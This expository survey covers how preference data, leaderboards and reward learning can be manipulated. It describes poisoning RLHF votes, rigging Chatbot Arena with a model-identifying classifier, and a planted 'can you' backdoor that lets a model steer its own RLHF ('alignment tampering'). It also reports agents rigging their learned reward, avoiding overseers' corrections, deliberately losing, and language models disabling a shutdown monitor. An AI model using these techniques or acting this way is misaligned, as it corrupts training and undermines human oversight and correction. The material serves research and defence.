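| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
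| Code with a security flaw | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

The open-ended results matter more in practice because most people don't give a chatbot two answers to choose from. A model that guessed would choose the attacker's answer to a two-option question half the time, so a rate of 51% suggests that the model no longer favored the true answer but had not learned to favor the false one.

The attack was much better at making the model write insecure code than at making it state false facts without prompting. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to override facts it has learned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer to 16% of open-ended questions.

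The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time on two-option questions. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the ordinary votes are about other subjects and do little to counteract the attacker's. This fits Wojtowicz and colleagues' result that an annotator's influence on a choice depends on their share of its labels. An attacker who asks about something nobody else asks about supplies all the relevant votes, however large the dataset is. Honest users give more protection on subjects that many of them also vote on.

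The attack barely affected the model's general ability. When the attacker had privileged access, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. Scores were also roughly stable when the attacker could use only prompts and votes, so a developer who checked only general ability would not notice the attack.

The effect was much smaller with direct preference optimisation, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. The attacker's prompts also produced varied answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, which gave the answer the attacker wanted 43% of the time, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the votes.

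Developers retrain their models repeatedly, so an attack can build up over time or fade away. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse a service that shows users several outputs and trains its next model on the ones they choose. A fraction φ of the users work for a competitor and try to pull the model away from what genuine users want. Let v be e raised to the reward that genuine users assign to an output, and let w be the same for the malicious users. If users choose from a large number of outputs and the service trains only on their choices, one round of retraining changes the average of v by

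(1 − φ) × variance(v) / average(v) + φ × covariance(v, w) / average(w)

The first term is never negative, because genuine users always pull the model towards what they like. The second term is negative when the malicious users favour what genuine users dislike. Wei and Zhang prove that the average keeps rising if the covariance is positive. This guarantee does not hold when the covariance is negative, even if real data is mixed in.

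An attack can still fail when the guarantee is lost. Suppose a model produces two kinds of output, A and B. Genuine users give A three times the weight of B, and malicious users do the reverse. According to Wei and Zhang's formula for retraining, B disappears over time if fewer than a quarter of users are malicious. With 30% malicious users, the model settles at 90% A and 10% B, and with 40% it settles at 70% A. Genuine users outvote the attackers here because both groups vote on the same outputs, unlike in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker chose the subject.

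### Rigging a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, users vote without knowing which two models they are comparing, and the votes determine a ranking that developers use to promote their models. The site calculates each model's score with the Bradley-Terry formula.

An attacker who waits for a particular model to appear and votes for it can need more than 10,000 votes to move it up a single place, because the site has more than 190 models and any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient method that uses every comparison. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. For example, if the model just above the target loses to a third model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. The attacker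 trains a classifier to recognise models from their answers, then casts whichever vote helps the target most.

Min and colleagues simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of rigged votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, and assuming the attacker always knew which models were being compared, the new method moved the target up about ten places on average, while voting only when the target appeared moved it up about four. The new method still gained five or six places when the target never appeared in the attacker's comparisons. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to identify the models from their answers, the gain was three to five places. Filters reduced these gains but did not eliminate them.

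Someone who could alter or delete existing votes would need far fewer. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much each vote contributes to a ranking and changed the most influential ones. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, reversing three votes or removing five changed which model came first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) also found that removing 0.003% of votes could change the top of a ranking.

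Such small changes can matter only when the leading models are almost tied. In MT-Bench, a smaller set of 3,355 human judgements, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 92 votes to change the winner. Across their datasets, it took about 13 times as many changes on average to put one model ahead of another by more than the statistical uncertainty. Randomly chosen changes had almost no effect on the overall order, so the danger is someone who can see the whole record and choose what to remove.

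A reward model isn't necessarily as fragile as a leaderboard. A tiny change in score can decide which model ranks first, but the same change in a reward model would barely affect the policy unless the developer optimised very hard against it. Rigged votes do more lasting damage if a developer trains on them or uses the leaderboard to decide which version of a model to release.

Leaderboards can also mislead people without any false votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that large developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. This is the same selective disclosure that Arieli and Stewart analysed, except that readers of the rankings may not know it happens. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) extends the research on leaderboard attacks to image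 generators.

### Groups that act together

Users who could achieve little on their own can coordinate. For example, fans might agree to play and rate a musician's songs so that a platform recommends them more often. When several groups do this at once, they can interfere with each other without knowing it.

Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, tested whether groups could steer a small language model that sorts CVs by job. The members of each group inserted a particular character every 20 words in their CVs and labelled them with a job the group had chosen, aiming to make the trained model assign that job to any CV containing the character. A group acting alone could succeed almost every time, but when a second group acted at the same time, the first group's success could fall by up to 75%.

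In the most surprising case, the two groups had chosen different characters and different jobs, so neither had reason to expect a conflict. The model's software treated the two characters as identical, so the model received contradictory lessons about them. One group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With a different pair of characters, the groups slightly helped each other when few people took part, and groups that wanted the same job lost little by acting together.

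Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people rating films. Two groups promoting their own films helped each other, as did two groups trying to push films down the rankings. A group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even though their tastes were as different as possible. Attackers therefore won't reliably cancel each other out, and a group with a legitimate complaint may not be heard.

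Coordinated ratings can also make a system better. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study recommenders that summarise everyone's ratings as a limited number of shared patterns of taste. Such a system can discard a small group's pattern because it is too weak, and recommend popular items to the group's members instead. Other users can correct this by giving high ratings to something they don't want themselves.

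In an invented example, a hundred people rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and four people do the opposite. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is here the square root of the number of people who share it, so the two strengths are 10 and 2. If the system discards every pattern with a strength of 3 or less, it recommends the popular book to everyone.

If 40 of the hundred rate the niche book 0.5, the strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 3.1, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the four people who want it. The hundred still get the popular book because they all rated it higher. With 20 participants, the strength reaches 2.8 and the recommendations don't change. If all hundred take part, it falls to 1.8, because their ratings of the two books rise and fall together and the system treats them as mostly one pattern.

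Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group can help some users in this way without making anyone's recommendations worse. Their main result assumes that the majority and the minority like completely different items, and that the people who benefit like only the item being promoted. The false ratings must be high enough to preserve the minority's pattern but lower than the participants' ratings of their own favourites. The platform can also gain, through more accurate recommendations or more activity on the site.

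To test the idea under less restrictive conditions, they trained a language model to recommend books using data from 85,238 users of Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They chose ten little-known books and changed the data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had promoted them. Before the change, the model recommended each book to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who wanted it. Afterwards it recommended each to at least 90%, while its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. Each book had only 10 to 26 test readers, and few real campaigns could expect 80% of users to join.

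In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what others see. A platform that removed all such activity would stop some manipulation, but in the Goodreads experiment it would also have gone back to recommending popular books to readers who wanted something else.

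## Learning processes that the learner itself can steer

Annotators, vendors and users are outside the system that learns from them, but a system that acts while it is still learning what to aim for can also shape the evidence it learns from. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse when this can happen and what results in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Developers often finish learning a reward function before they optimise against it. If learning and optimisation overlap, an agent can also raise its score by changing the feedback people give.

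### Riggable and influenceable processes

The agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The full sequence is its history, h. A reward function, R, scores every complete history. A learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history, P(R | h). This definition is broad enough to include a rule that lets the agent write down a reward and then adopt it.

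If the agent chooses its actions by a policy π, then

expected learned reward = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

The result is itself a reward function, a weighted mix of all those the agent might learn. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the interaction, this mix is the same for all policies. Otherwise, it is riggable.

Uninfluenceable processes meet a stricter condition, which is that the reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent merely discovers them. There must be a fixed rule, P(R | μ), that links each possible environment μ to reward functions, so that

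P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. If no such rule exists, the process is influenceable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because the agent's later beliefs about its environment must average to its prior beliefs, whatever actions the agent takes.

### A child asks a parent about a career

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as their reward function. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1. The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

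| The child's prior | Expected reward after asking the mother | Expected reward after asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
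| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

With the first prior, the right career is already a fact about the world, and either parent can reveal it.

With the second, the choice of parent doesn't change the average, but it can change the outcome. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. A rule based only on facts would have to assign both careers to this world, which no rule can do.

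With the third prior, the child learns nothing by asking and chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. In general, this learning rule is unriggable exactly when both parents are equally likely to say banker, and uninfluenceable exactly when the parents are certain to agree.

A riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward to get the reward function it prefers. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this if it acts optimally, and that every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

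### Inverting the reward at chess

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 1 point if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded as white if white does not win, and as black if white wins.

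Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent wins half its games when it tries, and can always lose, the swap raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. The agent therefore makes the swap and deliberately loses every game, even though its designers wanted a chess player.

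Armstrong and colleagues note that the expected reward in an unriggable process is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Bayes plausibility puts the same constraint on a receiver's beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues do not cite the research on persuasion, but the parallel is close, since the agent's policy corresponds to the signal and the learned reward to the posterior. The constraint fixes the average but not what happens in each state. The prosecutor still gets 30 innocent people convicted while keeping the judge's average belief at 0.3, and the chess agent still gets the wrong reward function in every game while keeping the average at one half.

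The agent has more freedom than the prosecutor, however. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she would reverse her reading of the results if the prosecutor swapped the meanings of "incriminating" and "exonerating". An unriggable learning rule need not correct for such a swap. The chess rule uses the swapped rewards unchanged, much as the learning receiver in Chen and Lin's game keeps trusting a message after the sender has changed what it means. An uninfluenceable process does correct for the swap, because it interprets each observation in light of the actions that led to it.

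Even then, the agent can choose how much to learn. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, gives the example of a coin that has already landed and determines the agent's reward. If the agent looks, it becomes certain of its reward function; otherwise, it stays uncertain. Looking changes the spread of the agent's possible beliefs but not their average. This freedom is less worrying in an uninfluenceable process, where the agent is effectively both sender and receiver. Apart from any time or resources spent finding out, knowing more about its reward can only help it choose better actions. Its payoff is therefore convex in its own beliefs, which is the case where a sender prefers full disclosure.

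### Why unriggable is almost uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, under which the agent has the same chance of making each observation and the same expected reward after each history. The same behaviour is therefore optimal in both.

The chess agent shows why this shouldn't reassure us. Suppose the reward function is settled before the agent acts, and the coin always lands to match it. If the agent is due to be rewarded for a white win, the coin lands heads if the agent has left the rule alone and tails if it has made the swap. The coin still looks fair. The agent now has no influence over its reward function, but it can choose which side to play, and it does best by taking the side it is rewarded for beating. So it makes the swap and loses on purpose,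 exactly as before. Real coins don't work this way, and *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the theorem may need "impossible" environments.

A second post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, compares the two-parent scenario with one that has only two possible worlds, one for each answer. With the right probabilities, the child is as likely to hear a given answer in one scenario as in the other. A child who can ask only once cannot tell parents who always agree from parents who answer independently, because that would require knowing what the other parent would have said.

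### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what would have happened under a different policy. They illustrate this with three instructions about a reward written in an envelope:

- An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago has an uninfluenceable process, because it cannot change the past.
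- If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself.
- If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write in the envelope, but this tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

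To apply this to a learning process, the designers choose a default policy, π₀. For each possible environment, they take the histories that π₀ would produce and apply the original learning rule to them:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent can follow another policy, but its reward function is the one it would have learned under the default policy π₀. If the default is to ask the mother, the answer she would give determines the child's reward, and a conversation with the father matters only as evidence about that answer.

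Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid. The agent starts next to the father, with the mother two squares away on the other side, money directly above and a stethoscope directly below. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an equal mix of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Both agents learned by trial and error, and each setup ran 1,000 times.

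| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its score under the reward it learned | Its score under the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then returns for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
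| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to ask the mother. She is certain to say "banker", but the learning rule gives the agent the full banker reward only after it has asked her.

The second row shows selection by the learner. Either parent would say "doctor", which would limit the agent's reward to 1, so the agent does best by never asking. It keeps the half-and-half mix and collects half the value of the money. No false evidence is involved, and the agent's own score does not show the problem.

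In the third row, the agent asks the father only because he is closer. It scores slightly higher than the counterfactual agent if we judge it by the reward it learned, but less than half as high by the mother's answer.

### What designers must settle in advance

The counterfactual agent does well in the grid because the designers chose the right default policy. If the father were the better judge of careers, the same construction would make the agent follow the mother's mistakes. An uninfluenceable process can also learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to learn what people want by asking two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it immediately asks one at random and believes the answer, it has a proper learning process that is wrong half the time. It could avoid these errors by first working out which guard is honest,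 but if it updates only once it is sure, it can put off becoming sure whenever it expects an unwelcome answer.

The designers also have to define their terms. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the process is "ask a parent", someone must specify what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. Otherwise the agent could satisfy the rule in ways nobody intended.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the counterfactual construction with direct Bayesian learning, in which the agent treats the user's true reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. Direct learning requires a prior over reward functions and a likelihood that specifies how feedback depends on the true one. The agent never observes the true reward, so it cannot learn the likelihood from data, and the designers have to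 supply it. If that likelihood assumes roughly rational users, the agent will misinterpret feedback that it has corrupted. The counterfactual approach avoids this problem, but the agent must be able to predict how people would have responded under the default policy. To do so, it must be able to learn what causes their feedback, and those causes must work the same way under that policy and the agent's actual one.

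Both approaches leave the agent with a reason to seek information, and it may do so in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about the user's preferences.

Designers who are unsure of their specification would want to correct it as they go. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because people's revisions depend on what they see. Suppose designers who watch an agent replace its reward function half the time, and designers who see nothing never do. The agent can then change the average reward it will learn by staying out of sight. A counterfactual agent has no reason to hide, but Everitt and colleagues note that it may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. A correction prompted by the agent's own actions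 is one example.

Other designs soften this conclusion by changing what the agent optimises while leaving the process open to revision. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as though its current reward function would govern all its future actions. In their example, the agent's initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent rewrites its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds. An agent that foresees the correction and tries to keep its current aim avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that plans as though nothing will change neither avoids the user nor tampers with its reward function, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. This works if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world. But the agent does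 not prepare for a change of aim, whereas an uninfluenceable learner can plan for several possible reward functions.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) rewards each action for how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent then gains nothing by preventing an update. When Hudson described such a goal in prompts to three language models, the rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73% to 1%.

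### When people's preferences can change

All these methods protect the learned reward function, but not necessarily the person it came from. Koen Holtman made this objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman's design, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), lets people change the agent's reward through an input terminal and has the agent plan as if later inputs did not affect its score. This removes the direct incentive to control the terminal.

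*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is about people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI does. One objective it examines, which closely resembles the counterfactual construction, scores each action by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing.

This objective can still reward harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Without the AI, he would never pursue this ambition but would go on wanting to. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate the life. The AI serves the preferences he would have without it, which it cannot alter, so it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he rejects his old ambition.

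Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider it at least as good as inaction. In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He objects to this beforehand but would approve of it afterwards, so the only acceptable policy under this objective is to do nothing.

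Uninfluenceability can stop an agent from choosing its own reward, but someone still has to decide whose preferences count when the agent's actions change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences away from the course they would take under a baseline policy. The system's designers would have to choose that baseline, and the right choice varies with a person's culture and stage of life.

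## Models that write the responses they are judged on

The model in training usually writes the responses that annotators compare, so the learned reward depends on the model's own behaviour. This makes the process influenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. The model can influence the reward without changing a label or withholding a record, because its responses determine which traits annotators see together.

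### A trait that comes with quality

Suppose a model answers cooking questions with either a clear recipe that recommends a certain brand of pan or a muddled recipe that mentions no brand. Annotators who don't care about pans choose the clear recipe 90% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

The labels determine the size of this gap but not how much of it comes from clarity and how much from the brand. A reward model could give 2.2 points for clarity and nothing for the brand, 1.1 points for each, or nothing for clarity and 2.2 for the brand. All three reward models predict the labels equally well and differ only on responses that the model hasn't written, such as a clear recipe without the brand and a muddled one with it. The first reward model predicts that 90% of people would choose the clear recipe, the second 50% and the third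 10%.

More labels of the same kind can't show which is right, just as more records from a selective supplier can't show how many losses he withheld. The comparisons that would separate clarity from the brand were never made. An audit would find nothing wrong, because every label is honest and no record is missing.

In practice, quality and irrelevant traits are rarely linked so completely. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study weaker links for a simple class of policies, using a linear approximation to direct preference optimisation (DPO). They prove that if a trait is more common in winning responses, or correlates with differences in quality, training generally gives the trait some weight of its own. Unlimited data from the same source doesn't remove this weight, unless people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula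 exactly and the model measures quality perfectly. In that case, the weight falls to zero as the data grow. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so a trait that helps to predict quality still improves their predictions.

### Training a model to tie a word to quality

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how far a model can influence its own preference data. They define alignment tampering as such influence when it leads RLHF to reinforce undesired behaviour. The irrelevant trait they tested was frequent use of the word "AI".

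The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples written by GPT-4.1-mini. The examples with the trait were accurate and safe, and used the word in almost every sentence. Those without it were unhelpful and told the user to do harmful things. To imitate a hidden backdoor, they linked the trait to prompts containing the phrase "can you", which appears in about a fifth of the prompts in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations. The fine-tuned model used the word in 42.4% of responses to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of responses to other prompts.

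The researchers then put this model through ordinary RLHF. It wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The top-ranked response became the winner of a comparison and the bottom-ranked one the loser. In 41.21% of these pairs, only the winner had the trait, while in 0.12% only the loser had it. Choosing the best and worst of four made the imbalance larger. About 19% of all the model's responses had the trait, compared with 44% of the winners and 3% of the losers.

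When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of responses with similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings did the opposite, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs.

People made much the same choices as GPT-4.1. Twenty annotators picked the best and worst of four responses to each of 993 prompts. Only the best response had the trait in 36.05% of cases, and only the worst had it in 1.31%.

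Hahm and colleagues optimised for these preferences with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy.

| Test | Trait rate before | Trait rate after |
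|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19% | 100% |
| DPO | 19% | 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, with Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model | 24% | 78% |
| Best of 16, with no trigger phrase | 45% | 97% |
| Best of 16, with only a slight difference in quality | 11% | 33% |

Responses also got better as the trait spread, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen a successful training run. Under PPO, the penalty for drifting from the original model did little to slow the change, because the researchers set its coefficient, β, to 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one over the other by about 22,000 in the idealised solution.

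The effect appeared in the test without a trigger phrase, so it doesn't depend on a backdoor. It does require a link between the trait and response quality. When the researchers trained a model whose responses were about equally good with and without the trait, best-of-N sampling did not increase the trait at all.

The same method worked for nine more consequential traits, all of which increased under best-of-N sampling. Three were propaganda themes (sexism, populism and militarism), three were brand promotion (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were goals that would help an AI system pursue almost any other goal (preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning). The model trained to use the word "AI" also skewed the comparisons when the prompts came from three other public datasets, where 4% to 12% of prompts contained the trigger phrase.

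### Why an unbiased reward model still spreads the trait

Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models trained on somebody else's data, but this did not avoid the problem. On pairs with similar content, all four usually gave a higher score to the response without "AI". But when they chose among the tampered model's own responses, best-of-N sampling still made the trait more common.

The scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, show why. On similar pairs, the word lowered the average score by about 4.5 points. Among the tampered model's responses, those with the word scored about 31 points higher on average than those without it, because they were much better in other ways. Choosing the response with the trait was the right decision given those candidates, since the reward model could not choose a good response without the trait if the policy hadn't written one.

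Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this. Let g be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Then, for each prompt,

change in trait rate under best-of-N = N × covariance(g, U^(N − 1))

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to rank near the top, whatever the reason. A similar result holds for RLHF with a drift penalty, where e^(r/β) replaces the power of U. In both cases the change is zero if the model never shows the trait or always does.

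The test without a trigger phrase came close to the largest increase possible. If 45.4% of the responses to every prompt had the trait, and those responses always beat the others, choosing the best of two would raise the rate to 70% and choosing the best of four would raise it to 91%. Hahm and colleagues measured 65.0% and 81.6%.

The trait can also spread through the reward model alone. To test this, the researchers used PPO to train two clean models, in which the word "AI" had no link with quality, against reward models fitted to the tampered comparisons. The trait rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are far smaller than the rise to 100% in the main experiment, which suggests that most of that rise came from the link between trait and quality in the model's own responses. Consistent with this, the reward model trained on the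 tampered comparisons gave the word a bonus of about 0.6 points on similar pairs, but scored the tampered model's responses about 8.5 points higher when they had the trait.

Hahm and colleagues mixed ordinary HH-RLHF data with pairs in which only the winning response had the trait. When these pairs made up 5% of the dataset, best-of-N sampling with the resulting reward model increased the trait about as much as it did with the fully tampered dataset. The other 95% probably offered little protection because few of those comparisons involved the trait. Similarly, honest votes on other subjects did little to counteract the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study.

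### Remedies that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues first tried five rounds of iterative RLHF, in which the developer collects new comparisons from the improved model, adds them to the old ones and trains a new reward model. The trait spread almost as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth.

By then the best model used the word in nearly every response, so most new comparisons were between two responses that contained it. Such pairs give no information about whether using the word is desirable. The share of pairs in which only the winner used the word fell from 41.21% to 16.88%, but the share in which only the loser used it remained close to zero, at 0.04%. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

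They then tested three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns in the data. InfoRM discards information about a response if it doesn't help predict the label. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. RRM adds comparisons in which the losing response was written for a different prompt, so that traits unrelated to the prompt appear more evenly among winners and losers. The table shows the results under PPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat the starting model, counting ties as half a win, so 0.5 means no improvement.

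| Reward model | Highest trait rate | Win rate reached | Similar pairs in which it favoured "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 0.9 | 96.8% |
| RRM | 67% | 0.70 | 62.6% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 0.64 | 87.0% |

WARM and InfoRM favoured the word more often than the ordinary reward model did. This makes sense because the trait did help predict the labels, so InfoRM would not be expected to discard it, and WARM's averaging of several models doesn't remove an error that they all learned from the same data. None of the three prevented the trait from spreading under best-of-N sampling.

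The recipe example shows why removing the trait lowers quality. If a developer takes 2.2 points off every response that mentions the brand, the clear recipe and the muddled one get the same reward, so training no longer favors clear writing. A smaller deduction still favors clear writing, but it also favors mentioning the brand. As long as the model writes only these two kinds of recipe, it can't become clearer without mentioning the brand more often. The developer needs clear recipes that don't mention the brand, which another model or a human editor could write.

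Several methods supply comparisons of this kind, or give more weight to existing ones. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the trait, with the winner chosen at random. A reward model that favours the trait then makes errors on these pairs, and training reduces the weight it gives the trait. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), achieves similar reductions with fewer ties by choosing the pairs in which the trained model's scores for the two responses differ most. Making the ties requires knowing how to change the trait without affecting quality.

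In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed the weights of existing comparisons to make a reward model rely less on length and formatting. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test pairs where the worse response had the more elaborate style, but fell by 14.0 points on pairs where the better response did and style had been a useful clue. The method needs a benchmark that measures the reliance on style, so it can't target a trait nobody has thought to test for.

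Another approach is to ask annotators why they chose a response. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses stated reasons to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones in simulated robot tasks. Methods without these reasons soon stopped improving as comparisons were added, because the additional data reinforced their reliance on the wrong features. Collecting a reason for every comparison can be expensive.

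### Looking for two kinds of response

Hahm and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't require knowing the trait. Their tampered model wrote two distinct kinds of response to the same prompt, one with much higher rewards than the other, and the detector relies on this pattern.

For each prompt, the detector collects 512 responses and converts each into a list of numbers taken from the last layer of a language model. It splits the responses into high-reward and low-reward halves, and uses 256 of the responses to find the direction that best separates the two halves. It then places the other 256 along this direction and applies a statistical test for whether they form more than one cluster.

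The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary model. "Can you" was the most common word pair in the flagged prompts, so the test could help a developer find an unknown trigger. Its AUROC was 0.74, meaning it rated a random prompt with the trigger as more suspicious than a random one without it 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hahm and colleagues report a false positive rate of 56%. They give the detector's precision as 0.44, so this figure is the share of flagged prompts that did not contain the trigger. The detector also missed 44% of the prompts that did contain it. Some false alarms occurred because responses without the trait varied in quality, as any model's responses normally do. A trait that became gradually more common as responses improved, without forming a separate cluster, would be even harder to detect this way.

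### Planted and natural correlations

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between trait and quality through training, and they say it is an open question whether the link arises in ordinary training. Someone with access to a model's earlier training data might plant such a link and rely on the developer's own RLHF to strengthen it, without needing to influence any annotators.

Alignment tampering does not require the model to scheme. The tampered model's habit of using the word in good responses was enough, and the model did not need to know it was in training or aim for a particular outcome. Other work from 2026, such as Jang, Falck and colleagues' *Exploration Hacking*, studies models that hold back behaviour during training to influence the result.

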